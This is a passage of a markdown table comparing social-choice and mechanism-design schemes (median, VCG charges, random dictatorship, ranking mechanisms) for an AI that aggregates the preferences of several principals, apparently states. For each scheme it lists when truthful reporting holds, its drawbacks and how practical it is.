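| Median | Always, if each principal has one preferred level on a single scale | Ignores how far apart the principals are | Good for a single number, but two states must agree on a fixed third one |
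| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Approximately, with enough data and no trade-offs between features | Large losses with few principals or lopsided opinions | Poor |
| VCG charges | Always, if the AI finds the exact best outcome and principals do not collude | Money leaves the group, and wealth buys influence | Possible with a third party to take the surplus |
| Random dictatorship | Always | Never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite | Easy, especially if the states draw again each year |
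| Ranking mechanism | If principals prefer early rewards and must make a new pick each round | Every principal tries every action, and the final choice is partly random | Only for a short list of reversible plans |
| Limited strong claims | Nearly, over many independent decisions | A few forced errors, and the frequencies must be known | Good for routine operation, not for permanent choices |
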